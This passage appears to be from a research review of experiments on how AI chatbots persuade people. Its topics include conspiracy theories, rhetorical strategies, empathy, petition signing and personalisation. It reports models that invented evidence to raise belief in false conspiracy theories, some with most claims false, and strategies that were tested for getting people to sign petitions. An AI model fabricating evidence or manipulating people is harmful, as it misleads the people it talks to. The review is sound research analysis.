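*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false, so arguing for one usually meant arguing for a falsehood. In the first two experiments, the model had permission to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers withdrew that permission and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The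 table shows how far belief moved, on average, towards the model's side, and the share of the model's supporting claims that the fact-check rated false.

| Model | Moved towards the theory | Moved away from it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
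| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could invent evidence, it was about equally persuasive on average whether it argued for or against a conspiracy theory. People in the first experiment rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than those against them (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more new information from them. But large shifts in that experiment were more common toward the truth, with 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

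The accuracy instruction cut the effect of arguing for conspiracies by about two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against them roughly unchanged. False claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. This drop is the manipulation check, which measures whether an instruction changed the feature it was meant to change. The number of concrete, checkable claims per conversation barely changed (12.6 before the instruction and 12.0 after, averaged over both sides), so the model still produced about as much evidence.

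The instruction reduced persuasion both by weakening the model's case and by leading it to change sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it never tried to. Often it began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing the other side, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. For the overall average to be a 4.6-point increase, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the other 85.2%. The weaker case therefore accounts for the drop from 11.9 to 7.8, and changing sides accounts for the drop from 7.8 to 4.6. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model changing sides, but their figures suggest a fairly even split.

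This comparison needs care because, although the researchers randomised which side the model took, they recruited separate groups for the experiments with and without the accuracy instruction. The average age was 59 in the second experiment and 48 in the third. However, a difference between the groups could explain the result only if it weakened just one side's arguments, which seems unlikely.

A model can mislead people with accurate claims by picking suggestive facts and omitting the context. In the second experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average conversation. In the third experiment, the most accurate quarter raised belief by only 5.1 points, so the instruction probably did more than remove false statements. It may have led the model to supply the missing context or to hedge. However,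 each of these quarters has fewer than a hundred conversations, and the accurate ones in the second experiment may have been about theories with more real evidence.

The fourth experiment randomly assigned people to one of four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, with 40.7% of its claims false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82.1% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 88.6% false. The models differ in many ways besides honesty, but there is no sign in these results that people discount arguments that rely mostly on invented evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

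People were more cautious about what they would repeat in public than about what they believed privately. AI arguments against a theory lowered the share of people who would post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by at most 8.8 points, even with models that changed private belief equally in both directions.

### An instruction to fabricate

In one arm of the second experiment in *The levers of political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points (p = .006) and changed persuasion by −0.73 pp (p = .157). They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of whatever makes models persuasive, not a cause of persuasion. Across all conditions, they also found no sign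 that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

The p-value implies an interval for the change in persuasion from about −1.7 to +0.3 pp, so any benefit from this instruction was probably small. But the instruction barely changed the model's honesty. Even in a conversation with 25 claims, an extra 2.51% is little more than half a false claim. Even if lies were very persuasive, so few of them might have no visible effect. This arm shows that telling this model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, but it provides little evidence about whether fabrication itself persuades people.

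The conspiracy experiments changed the share of false claims much more, by about 17 percentage points on the side that promoted the theories, but they covered a different kind of topic. A model arguing for or against a tax can usually find plenty of true facts, so permission to invent more may add little, whereas a model arguing that the moon landing was faked soon runs out of them. If this explanation is right, listeners respond to what looks like evidence, and truth matters because it limits how much convincing material a model can find for a false position. This fits both sets of results, although nobody has tested it by using the same accuracy instruction on both kinds of topic with a single group of people.

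### What else changes along with the facts

The No Facts instruction banned reasoning as well as evidence. For example, the model couldn't object that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret, even though that objection uses no statistics or sources. The seven points therefore measure the combined value of evidence and reasoning.

The AI also told more stories in the No Facts arm. Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five. Compared with the baseline, the No Facts messages scored 1.90 standard deviations lower on facts and rebuttal, 0.77 lower on sources and experts, and 1.83 higher on stories, metaphors and examples. The experiment therefore compared conversations full of evidence with conversations full of stories. The measured loss understates the value of evidence if the stories persuaded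 people somewhat, and overstates it if they irritated people.

A model told not to use facts may irritate people. For example, someone who believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center might ask about residue in the dust. If the model replies that the theory is false and tells a story about a man who learned to let go of his suspicions, the believer could reasonably conclude that it has no answer. A voter who asks a campaign chatbot for a figure and doesn't get one might react the same way. In such cases, the instruction would make the model seem evasive as well as removing persuasive facts, and researchers would wrongly attribute the effects of both changes to the missing facts.

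Shortness is a less likely explanation. The Concise instruction cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its factual claims from 26.2 to 17.7, with no sign of a loss. The interval allows for a loss of at most 1.5 points, far less than seven. A better test of evasiveness would let the model cite as many specific facts as before, but only ones that don't bear on the person's reasons. The model would still sound informed and willing to answer, and only the relevant evidence would be missing.

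Even a perfect ablation would show only that this treatment needs evidence to work. Evidence might be less persuasive by itself, as in the car-free example, if facts persuade mainly when they answer the reasons a person has just given.

The model in the Just-the-Facts arm still held a conversation and chose its facts to fit the person, so the arm did not test whether facts alone are enough. The single message in the second experiment removed the conversation but still fitted the facts to the person. Neither experiment gave all believers the same list of facts. Older research on corrections comes closer to that. Costello and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which corrections of conspiracy theories and similar misinformation have reliable but modest effects, which often shrink or vanish among committed believers. The AI's facts had considerably larger effects, which suggests that their relevance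 to the person, or their number, matters too.

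## Do rhetorical strategies and empathy work as well as facts?

Campaigners and psychologists have many ways to persuade people without evidence, such as telling a story, appealing to their values, or listening before arguing. When Costello and colleagues banned their chatbot from using facts, it told more stories and persuaded people much less. But they hadn't asked it for stories, and it may not have told them well. The *Levers* experiments compare several of these strategies directly.

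### Eight prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues took most of the strategies in their eight prompts from research on political persuasion. The table gives each prompt's effect relative to the basic prompt, averaged over all three studies, and the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made per conversation in the third study.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Effect relative to basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation |
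|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Free combination | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use rhetorical devices found in UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
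| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's core moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.45 points either side of each estimate, so moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. But even deep canvassing moved opinion by nearly 7 points. The best and worst prompts are less than 4 points apart, so most of the effect doesn't depend on which strategy the model uses.

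Models that were free to combine strategies did 0.9 points worse than models given the information prompt, and made a little over half as many claims. They had a description of the information strategy and could have used it alone, but they mixed in techniques that worked less well.

The number of facts doesn't fully explain why some prompts were more persuasive than others. In the third study, the debate and social-norms prompts produced almost the same number of claims, yet the debate prompt was about 2 points more persuasive. Many of the claims under the social-norms prompt were presumably about what other people think, and these may be less likely to change someone's mind than claims about what a policy does.

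The ranking also depends on the model. In the first part of the first study, where most of the models were small, average opinion after the conversation was 65.9 with the debate prompt and 65.3 with the information prompt, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Those models made only 8.9 claims per conversation when told to use information. Deep canvassing's disadvantage grew from 0.7 points in the second study to 3.5 in the third, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. One possible reason is that the newer models more closely followed the instruction to listen. With about seven turns in a conversation, a model that used three to ask questions had few left to argue.

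### Listening and questioning

Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning. In a field experiment that David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in 2016, canvassers used it to reduce prejudice against transgender people, and the change lasted. It is therefore surprising that AI models told to use deep canvassing are less persuasive than models simply told to persuade. Researchers have also tried other forms of listening.

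Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, tested a chatbot that asked people for their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory and their doubts about it, without arguing or offering facts. Street epistemology is a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they came to hold a belief and how reliable their reasons are. Participants rated several conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and the researchers picked one that each person had rated 6 or higher. Some participants then talked with the chatbot about that theory, while others wrote down either their doubts or their reasons for believing it, without any AI.

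Belief fell in all three groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the chatbot did not do significantly better than an empty text box. The drop in belief is weak evidence that questioning persuades people, because every group reflected in some way and none did an unrelated task. Some of the drop may be drift of the kind seen in *Just the Facts*, since everyone had started with a high rating. Even people who wrote only reasons in favour of their theory believed it less afterwards. They may have found that they could explain it less well than they had thought, which is the idea behind the experiment, but drift would produce the same result.

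*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) included a conversation based on motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people talk through their own reasons for changing. The study's interactive messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### Warmth and a human-like manner

Listening is a strategy, but a model can also be warm while presenting evidence. It is hard to vary warmth while keeping the arguments the same, because a model told to be kind may also write more, concede more points or leave out its harshest evidence.

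One way to vary empathy alone is to write the replies in advance. *Empathetic responses by AI legal assistants and user over-disclosure* describes three replies to the same consumer dispute, with the same facts and legal advice but different amounts of empathy. Two researchers rated every sentence for qualities such as reassurance and companionship. The experiment studied how much people would disclose to the assistant, not persuasion, but its materials show how hard it is to change only the empathy. The most empathetic reply was still 9% longer than the plainest one, because the reassurance added words. Prewritten replies also can't respond to what a particular person has said, and responding in that way is a large part of what people mean by empathy.

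*Personalized to Persuade* tested an assistant in live conversations and gave every version the same arguments. Adding greetings, praise and emojis to an otherwise neutral assistant made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale but did not detectably change people's decisions. This is evidence against surface friendliness, but it is poor evidence about empathy, because an assistant can praise a question without understanding it.

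In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested how a human-like manner affects persuasion. Their 955 participants described either a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject, and GPT-4o argued against it with facts over two rounds of conversation. The researchers independently randomised whether they described the partner as an AI tool or an expert, and whether they gave the model a neutral prompt or told it to talk like a human.

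Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and the other beliefs fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the style had a significant effect, and neither did any interaction (all p-values were above .25). Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model that leaves out both factors. The figure is so large partly because the comparison removes six terms at once (two main effects and four interactions). If each term contributed equally, the evidence against each would be about 9 to 1 (9⁶ is roughly 530,000), which is decent evidence and similar to the Bayes factors in *Just the Facts*.

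The confidence intervals are also wider than you would expect from the Bayes factor. The estimated difference between the two types of belief has a margin of about plus or minus 2.4 points, and in a balanced design the main effects of label and style have about the same margin. A p-value above .25 means that each estimate was within about 1.4 points of zero. A human-like style could therefore have added or removed nearly 4 points at most, which is half of the average effect. The AI's manner is therefore unlikely to account for most of the persuasive effect, but it could still make a modest contribution.

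### What people believe about the speaker

The label in that experiment didn't convince everyone. Among people told that they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in ways that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. The researchers found no difference between the labels when they excluded the people who suspected an AI, but excluding people based on what they say afterwards can make the groups less comparable.

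A later experiment did find that a chatbot persuaded people more when they thought it was human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against COVID-19 conspiracy theories, using the same prompt throughout and changing only who people were told they were talking to. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

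However, Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human, keeping about 180. People who see through a false identity may also be harder to persuade, and the researchers had no way to remove similar people from the AI-label group. If the 87 had moved only as much as the AI-label group, the gap between the labels would shrink from 5.9 points to 4.0. If they had moved no more than the control group, it would shrink to 1.4. The excluded people started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, which is reassuring, but it doesn't show that they would have responded the same way.

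Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from the earlier one: people may care more about who is speaking when the topic is their health, and they may have become warier of chatbots. Both are plausible, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

Other information about the speaker can also make an AI less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose reduces its effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people strongly warned about the model's bias were less likely to call it persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. The Overt arm of *Just the Facts* showed no clear loss of persuasion, but it couldn't rule out a large one. So facts can be less persuasive when people are suspicious of the speaker, though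 there is little sign so far that friendliness helps.

### The strategy or the model's attempt at it

A proponent of storytelling or deep canvassing could object that these experiments test how well language models carry out a strategy, not how well the strategy works. A model has no personal experiences, so when asked to share some, it has to invent them or borrow someone else's. A human canvasser has given up an evening to listen, and the person who answers the door may respond to that effort. Models are much better suited to the information prompt because they can recall relevant facts faster than any human.

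Some evidence supports this objection. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found that human-written messages in the studies it reviewed were typically more emotionally vivid and personally engaging than model-written ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also qualify their conclusion about the strategies with "at least as implemented by current AI".

The usual reply is that people who deploy these systems control the prompts. A campaign manager who wants a persuasive chatbot can write "tell stories" or "use evidence", and the *Levers* experiments estimate the effect of each instruction. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the stories failed because stories are unpersuasive or because the model told them badly.

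I think this reply is a reason to trust the ranking of prompts, but it doesn't answer the objection as a claim about psychology. The reply also implies that the ranking could go out of date. The effect of deep canvassing changed by almost 3 points between two studies run within a few months of each other, and a later model might tell much better stories. To find out whether a strategy is weak or the model carried it out badly, researchers could ask experienced canvassers or storytellers to rate the transcripts, or give human experts the same task in the same chat window.

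### From opinions to actions

All of these results concern what people say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether the same techniques get people to act. Its two experiments included 14,779 UK adults. An AI model talked with participants about one of eight causes, such as electoral reform or the treatment of pigs on farms, and tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The control group instead talked with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

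In the first experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave about 8 pence more of their study bonus to the organisation. In the second, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points on average.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people in each arm. Two gave information, one about the issue and one about what individual actions can achieve. Emotional activation used vivid images to arouse empathy and outrage, and anticipated regret asked people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. Identity labelling described the person as someone who acts on their values. Commitment escalation asked for agreement in small steps, and implementation intentions had the person plan when and how they would act. The last strategy let the model combine all of these.

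The combination raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. Implementation intentions raised it by 21.2 points, commitment escalation by 20.6, and information about the issue by 16.2, the smallest effect of the eight. Yet the issue-information prompt was among the best at raising people's support for the petition. In the first experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other prompts, while the effects on signing were almost the same (12 and 13 points).

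So facts lose their advantage when the outcome is a signature, and in the second experiment they did worse than the other seven strategies, though the difference was fairly small. The other strategies averaged about 20 points and facts 4 points less, and with arms of this size that gap has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Facts still had about four-fifths of the effect of the other strategies.

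### Do opinions and actions have different causes?

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues argue that rhetorical strategies and empathy do work as well as facts. Across the conditions of each experiment, effects on support were only weakly correlated with effects on signing (r = 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second), so a prompt or model that was good at changing opinions was not reliably good at getting signatures. In the first experiment, the conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support (r = 0.87) but not on signing (r = −0.15). The figures in the second were almost identical.

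The low correlations between support and signing are weak evidence by themselves, because the first comes from only 15 conditions and the second from only 8. The standard 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so either relationship could be fairly strong.

If the 15 conditions in the first experiment hardly differed in their true effects on signing, the correlation between signing rates and any other variable would also be close to zero. Each condition had a little over 400 people, so its signing rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and chance alone would spread 15 such rates over 7 or 8 points. This is less of a problem in the second experiment, where the strategies differed by more than chance would predict (p = .002).

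The contrast in learning is harder to dismiss. In the first experiment, the interval for the correlation between learning and support runs from about 0.65 to 0.96 and doesn't overlap with the interval for learning and signing, which runs from about −0.62 to 0.39. Whatever makes people say they learned a lot is much more closely associated with a change in opinion than with signing.

The two outcomes also use different scales, which exaggerates how much more the choice of strategy affects opinions than signing. Effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, more than a tenfold difference, while effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. But the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 points, so the 7.5-point range for signing is at least 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for support. The main difference is that every strategy had a large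 effect on signing, whereas some had almost none on support.

One reason may be that the model asked people to sign in every persuasive conversation, while the control group talked about something else and then saw the petition. Some people may have signed simply because they were asked, whatever the argument, which would raise all eight effects. Neither experiment had an arm in which the model asked people to sign without trying to persuade them. Signing also takes little effort, and the participants were paid. Facts might matter more for an action that people would think about for longer, such as getting vaccinated or giving a large sum.

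Opinions also changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did. The nurse from the earlier example might warm to the car-free centre after hearing about the night buses and still not sign. A cyclist who already rates the plan at 90 can't rate it much higher, but he might sign if the model helps him do it now. So facts could be the main reason the nurse's opinion changed without affecting the number of signatures.

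This explains the results even if facts sometimes lead to action. A person who moves from opposition to mild support may need several more conversations before signing a petition, and these experiments recorded what people did right after one conversation.

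## Does tailoring the message to the person add anything?

Tailoring, which most of the literature calls personalisation, means fitting a message to a person, either by using data about them or by answering what they have said. For example, a fact about night buses is relevant to the decision of a nurse who needs one after her shift, but not to a cyclist's. A model can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost.

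The word covers at least four things, and a result about one of them may not hold for the others.

| Kind of tailoring | What the model uses | What it might do with the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Profile data | Age, sex, party, personality scores | Mention schools, because many people her age have children |
| Stated opinion and reasons | Her first rating and her written explanation | Open with late-night transport instead of air quality |
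| Values or interests | What she cares about or knows well | Compare a congested street to a crowded ward |
| Answering | What she has just typed | Tell her that night staff are exempt |

An experimenter can remove any of the first three by withholding information from the model. Answering is much harder to remove, because a chatbot that ignored what people typed could hardly hold a conversation. So a "non-personalised" chatbot usually still answers the person. If the nurse mentions the last bus in her first message, the chatbot then has most of the information the personalised version started with. Comparing the two versions measures the effect of the extra data, which could be very small even if tailoring as a whole matters a lot.

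### Giving the model data about the person

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using such data in the *Levers* experiments. In the first study, they added the person's opinion rating and written explanation to the model's prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama models on a mix of conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the explanation and nine other items, including age, party, political knowledge and how important the person thought the issue was. In the second and third studies, they also trained a reward model on a similar mix, then randomised whether it received the person's data when choosing among candidate replies.

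| Method | Models | Effect of personalisation in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the prompt | Open models, study 1 | +0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| Data in the prompt | Developers' own chat models, study 1 | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| Data in the prompt | GPT-4o, second conversation of study 1 | +0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| Fine-tuning | Llama, study 2 | +0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| Reward model | Llama, study 2 | +0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
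| Fine-tuning and reward model | Llama, study 2 | +0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| Reward model | GPT models, study 2 | +0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| Reward model | GPT models and Grok-3, study 3 | +0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

Across all methods and studies, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (pp) of opinion change (interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved opinion by 8.5 pp, so personalisation made the models about 5% more persuasive. The information prompt added more than five times as much as personalisation.

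The personalised reward model had richer data than the prompt method and may have worked slightly better. The precision-weighted averages of the estimates in the table are about 0.67 pp (±0.43) for the reward model and 0.36 pp (±0.30) for the prompt, but chance could easily produce that gap. All of these figures measure the effect of supplying the data, whether or not the model used it well.

*Personalized to Persuade* describes a similar result from Lin and colleagues' election chatbots. The models in their first three experiments had each person's political preferences, and a later analysis of the conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, some people talked with a model that didn't personalise its answers, and the researchers found no significant difference. The earlier result may have arisen because people who say more about themselves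 give the model more to tailor its answers to and are also easier to persuade.

Some experiments can't measure whether using personal data makes messages more persuasive, because every persuasive arm uses it. The 2024 conspiracy study tailored all of its persuasive conversations to the person's own account. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compares several versions of a model, all of which write messages tailored to the reader's age, politics, values and so on. Its control group reads neutral texts. This is a reasonable way to compare the versions, but it can't separate the effect of personalisation from the rest of each version's effect.

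### Why the earlier experiments disagreed

Before *Levers* found a small effect, other studies had reported conflicting results. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported four studies in which messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles did better than non-personalised ones. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages written from people's demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4, given demographic data about its opponent in a short online debate, was much more persuasive than human debaters. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) puts GPT-4's success rate at roughly two-thirds of debates.

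Part of the disagreement comes from what the personalised AI is compared with. In the debate experiment, its odds of persuading people were 81.2% higher than those of human debaters, according to descriptions such as the one in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). *Successive Training Stages* instead cites the experiment as evidence of a consensus that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2% over a persuader without personal data. But the figure also includes the effect of every other difference between GPT-4 and a person typing in a chat window, such as how fast the model writes and how many facts it can recall. A model that made no use of the demographic data could still have beaten the humans. To find out what the data contributed, we need to compare GPT-4's persuasiveness with and without the data.

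The format probably matters too. A static message can be tailored only with data about the reader, but in a conversation the person supplies much of the same information. We would therefore expect data to help static messages more. The contrast between the Matz studies and *Levers* fits this, but Hackenburg and Margetts also used static messages and found no benefit.

The type of data might explain that exception. *Personalized to Persuade* describes an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring to a trait shouldn't help if people give that trait little weight in their own thinking. On this view, a message written for a 45-year-old man with a degree is unlikely to feel especially relevant to him, and personality or moral values are better targets. This is plausible, but *Levers* didn't test it, because its data were mostly about demographics and politics.

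Studies also measure different outcomes. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, note that in several of the studies with positive results, people rated the personalised messages as more persuasive. People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. In Caffier and colleagues' two experiments on charity appeals, the correlations between how persuasive people found an appeal and how much they gave were only 0.34 and 0.38.

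Sample size may be the biggest factor. Suppose the true effect of personalisation is 0.43 pp and ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier examples. Detecting the effect with 80% power would take about 38,000 people. An experiment with 1,000 people would have roughly a 7% chance of a significant result, and its estimate would have to be at least 1.9 points to reach significance, more than four times the true effect. Ordinary-sized experiments on an effect this small would mostly produce null results, with an occasional large positive one. The early literature roughly fits this pattern, but it was small. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* found only one study that explicitly implemented personalisation.

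### Three newer comparisons

More recent experiments separate the kinds of tailoring from each other, or from features that often accompany them.

*Personalized to Persuade*, the experiment that also varied warmth, tested what it calls "contextualisation", or framing a message around someone's background or interests. Its 407 participants read about a fictional city, Harborview, where experts recommended setting aside a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then used prewritten arguments to claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In the contextualised arms, it told people it would base its explanations on their work, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies from that field. The assistant didn't know what the person had decided about the budget, and people mostly asked it questions from a fixed list. This left little scope for other kinds of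 tailoring, so the experiment isolates framing by interests better than most.

Rahman and colleagues separated the effects of two kinds of personalisation. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Style-based personalisation adapted the AI's manner to the participant's personality, while context-based personalisation adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the participant's demographics and values. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same in all four conditions, each of which had 60 people.

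Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, in *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), studied Republicans who believed that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 US election. Only the first of their two experiments, with about 1,170 of the 1,802 participants, compared two kinds of tailoring. In the information-tailored arm, the model received the person's belief rating, their specific claim about fraud and their reasons for it. In the values-tailored arm, it also received a summary of the person's values and a request to fit its arguments to them. The comparison therefore estimates what values add to a message that already addresses the person's reasons, although the names of the arms suggest that it sets values against information.

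The table gives the main results. Positive numbers mean that tailoring made the AI more persuasive. The last column gives the smallest true effect that each comparison had 80% power to detect. Where the researchers don't report this figure, it is calculated from the comparison's standard error.

| Comparison | Effect (95% interval) | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues: personal data, all methods | +0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) | 0.3 pp |
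| *Personalized to Persuade*: contextualisation with a neutral tone | −7.1 points (−13.6 to −0.6) | 9.5 points |
| *Personalized to Persuade*: interaction with warmth | +11.3 points (2.0 to 20.5) | 13.3 points |
| Rahman and colleagues: context, share who changed their ranking | +24.2 pp (11.9 to 36.4) | 18 pp |
| Hopkins and colleagues: adding values, belief in election fraud | −1.3 points (−3.8 to 1.2) | 3.6 points |
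| Hopkins and colleagues: adding values, certainty about own claim | −2.0 points (−4.7 to 0.8) | 3.9 points |

In the flood experiment, references to the person's background made a neutral assistant about 7 points less persuasive and a warm one about 4 points more persuasive. Averaged over both tones, these references lowered persuasion by about 1.5 points, give or take 4.6, so their main effect could be zero. Both significant results are smaller than the effects the experiment could reliably detect. Estimates like these tend to be too large, as Gelman's simulation illustrates, so the true loss with a neutral tone may be much less than 7 points.

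If the loss is real, dilution might explain it, because the contextualised answers were about 21 words longer and the extra words weren't about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the effect of contextualisation with a neutral tone was no longer significant. However, the instruction to contextualise changed both length and readability, so the adjustment can't separate the effect of the extra words from that of the personal references. Length doesn't explain the interaction between contextualisation and tone, since contextualisation added the same number of words to warm and neutral answers. The researchers suggest that personal references fit a friendly assistant and seem out of place in a cold one.

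The stock experiment found a large effect in the other direction. With context-based personalisation, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. The odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). This estimate is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, an odds ratio of about 2.06, so it may be inflated too. But even the low end of the interval for the difference in changed rankings is 12 percentage points. People who received the personalised arguments said they felt more influenced, but their ratings of how correct, trustworthy and likeable the AI was were not detectably higher.

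Adapting the AI's style to the person's personality didn't reliably change rankings. But with only 120 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant effect if adapting the style changed the share of people who revised their ranking by 10 percentage points.

Framing by background most likely helped with stocks and not with flood barriers because someone's age and values bear on how they should invest. A 30-year-old with decades until retirement can reasonably put more weight on growth than a 70-year-old, so an AI that emphasises growth gives the younger person a better reason. A fondness for gardening has no bearing on whether a flood budget is too high. Similarly, telling the nurse about the exemption for night staff shows her how the policy would affect her, while comparing a congested street to a crowded ward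 only alludes to her job. *Personalized to Persuade* cites earlier work that fits this distinction, in which matching explanations to people's own criteria for a decision raised agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways, including their outcomes, that this explanation is only a guess.

*Dialogues on Democracy*, the election study, reports "no significant difference" between the two kinds of tailoring in its abstract. As with the "robust" arms of *Just the Facts*, this doesn't show that they work equally well. The information-tailored conversations lowered belief in election fraud by 3.7 points relative to a model that only told people they were wrong, and adding values could have removed most of that benefit without the difference being significant. The intervals suggest that adding values made the conversations at most about a point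 more effective on either measure, and it may have made them less effective.

### A message written for someone else

None of these designs removes all the tailoring while keeping everything else the same. A chatbot without data about the person can still respond to what they say. Replacing the conversation with a generic text prevents that, but it usually also changes the length and the number of facts. A better control is a message that the model wrote for a different person, with the same length and number of claims. For example, the nurse could read the reply written for the cyclist, which would be an equally polished argument for the same policy but would address the cyclist's concerns instead of hers.

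Caffier and colleagues come closest to this. They showed people six social media posts of up to 280 characters asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half and humans wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were written for people of the participant's own age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were "falsely personalized", meaning written for the opposite sort of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

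In the first experiment (658 people), matched posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. In the second (642 people), people who donated gave matched posts a share of their donations 7.2 percentage points larger than generic posts got (2.3 to 12.2), while mismatched posts did about as well as generic ones. The 7.2-point gain is an average over posts by humans and by GPT-4.5. The human writers in the second experiment were writing for people like themselves, which the researchers think may have helped.

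In the second experiment, people gave GPT-4.5's matched posts an average persuasiveness rating of 4.93 out of 7, its generic posts 4.94 and its mismatched posts 4.55. Matching therefore added nothing, and the gap of nearly 0.4 points between matched and mismatched posts is a penalty for addressing the wrong person. Without the generic posts, that penalty would have looked like a benefit of tailoring, so an experiment with a mismatched message also needs a generic one. The penalty is probably larger here than for a message intended for a random stranger, because the researchers reversed every trait they could. They also controlled only the posts' maximum length, not the number of claims.

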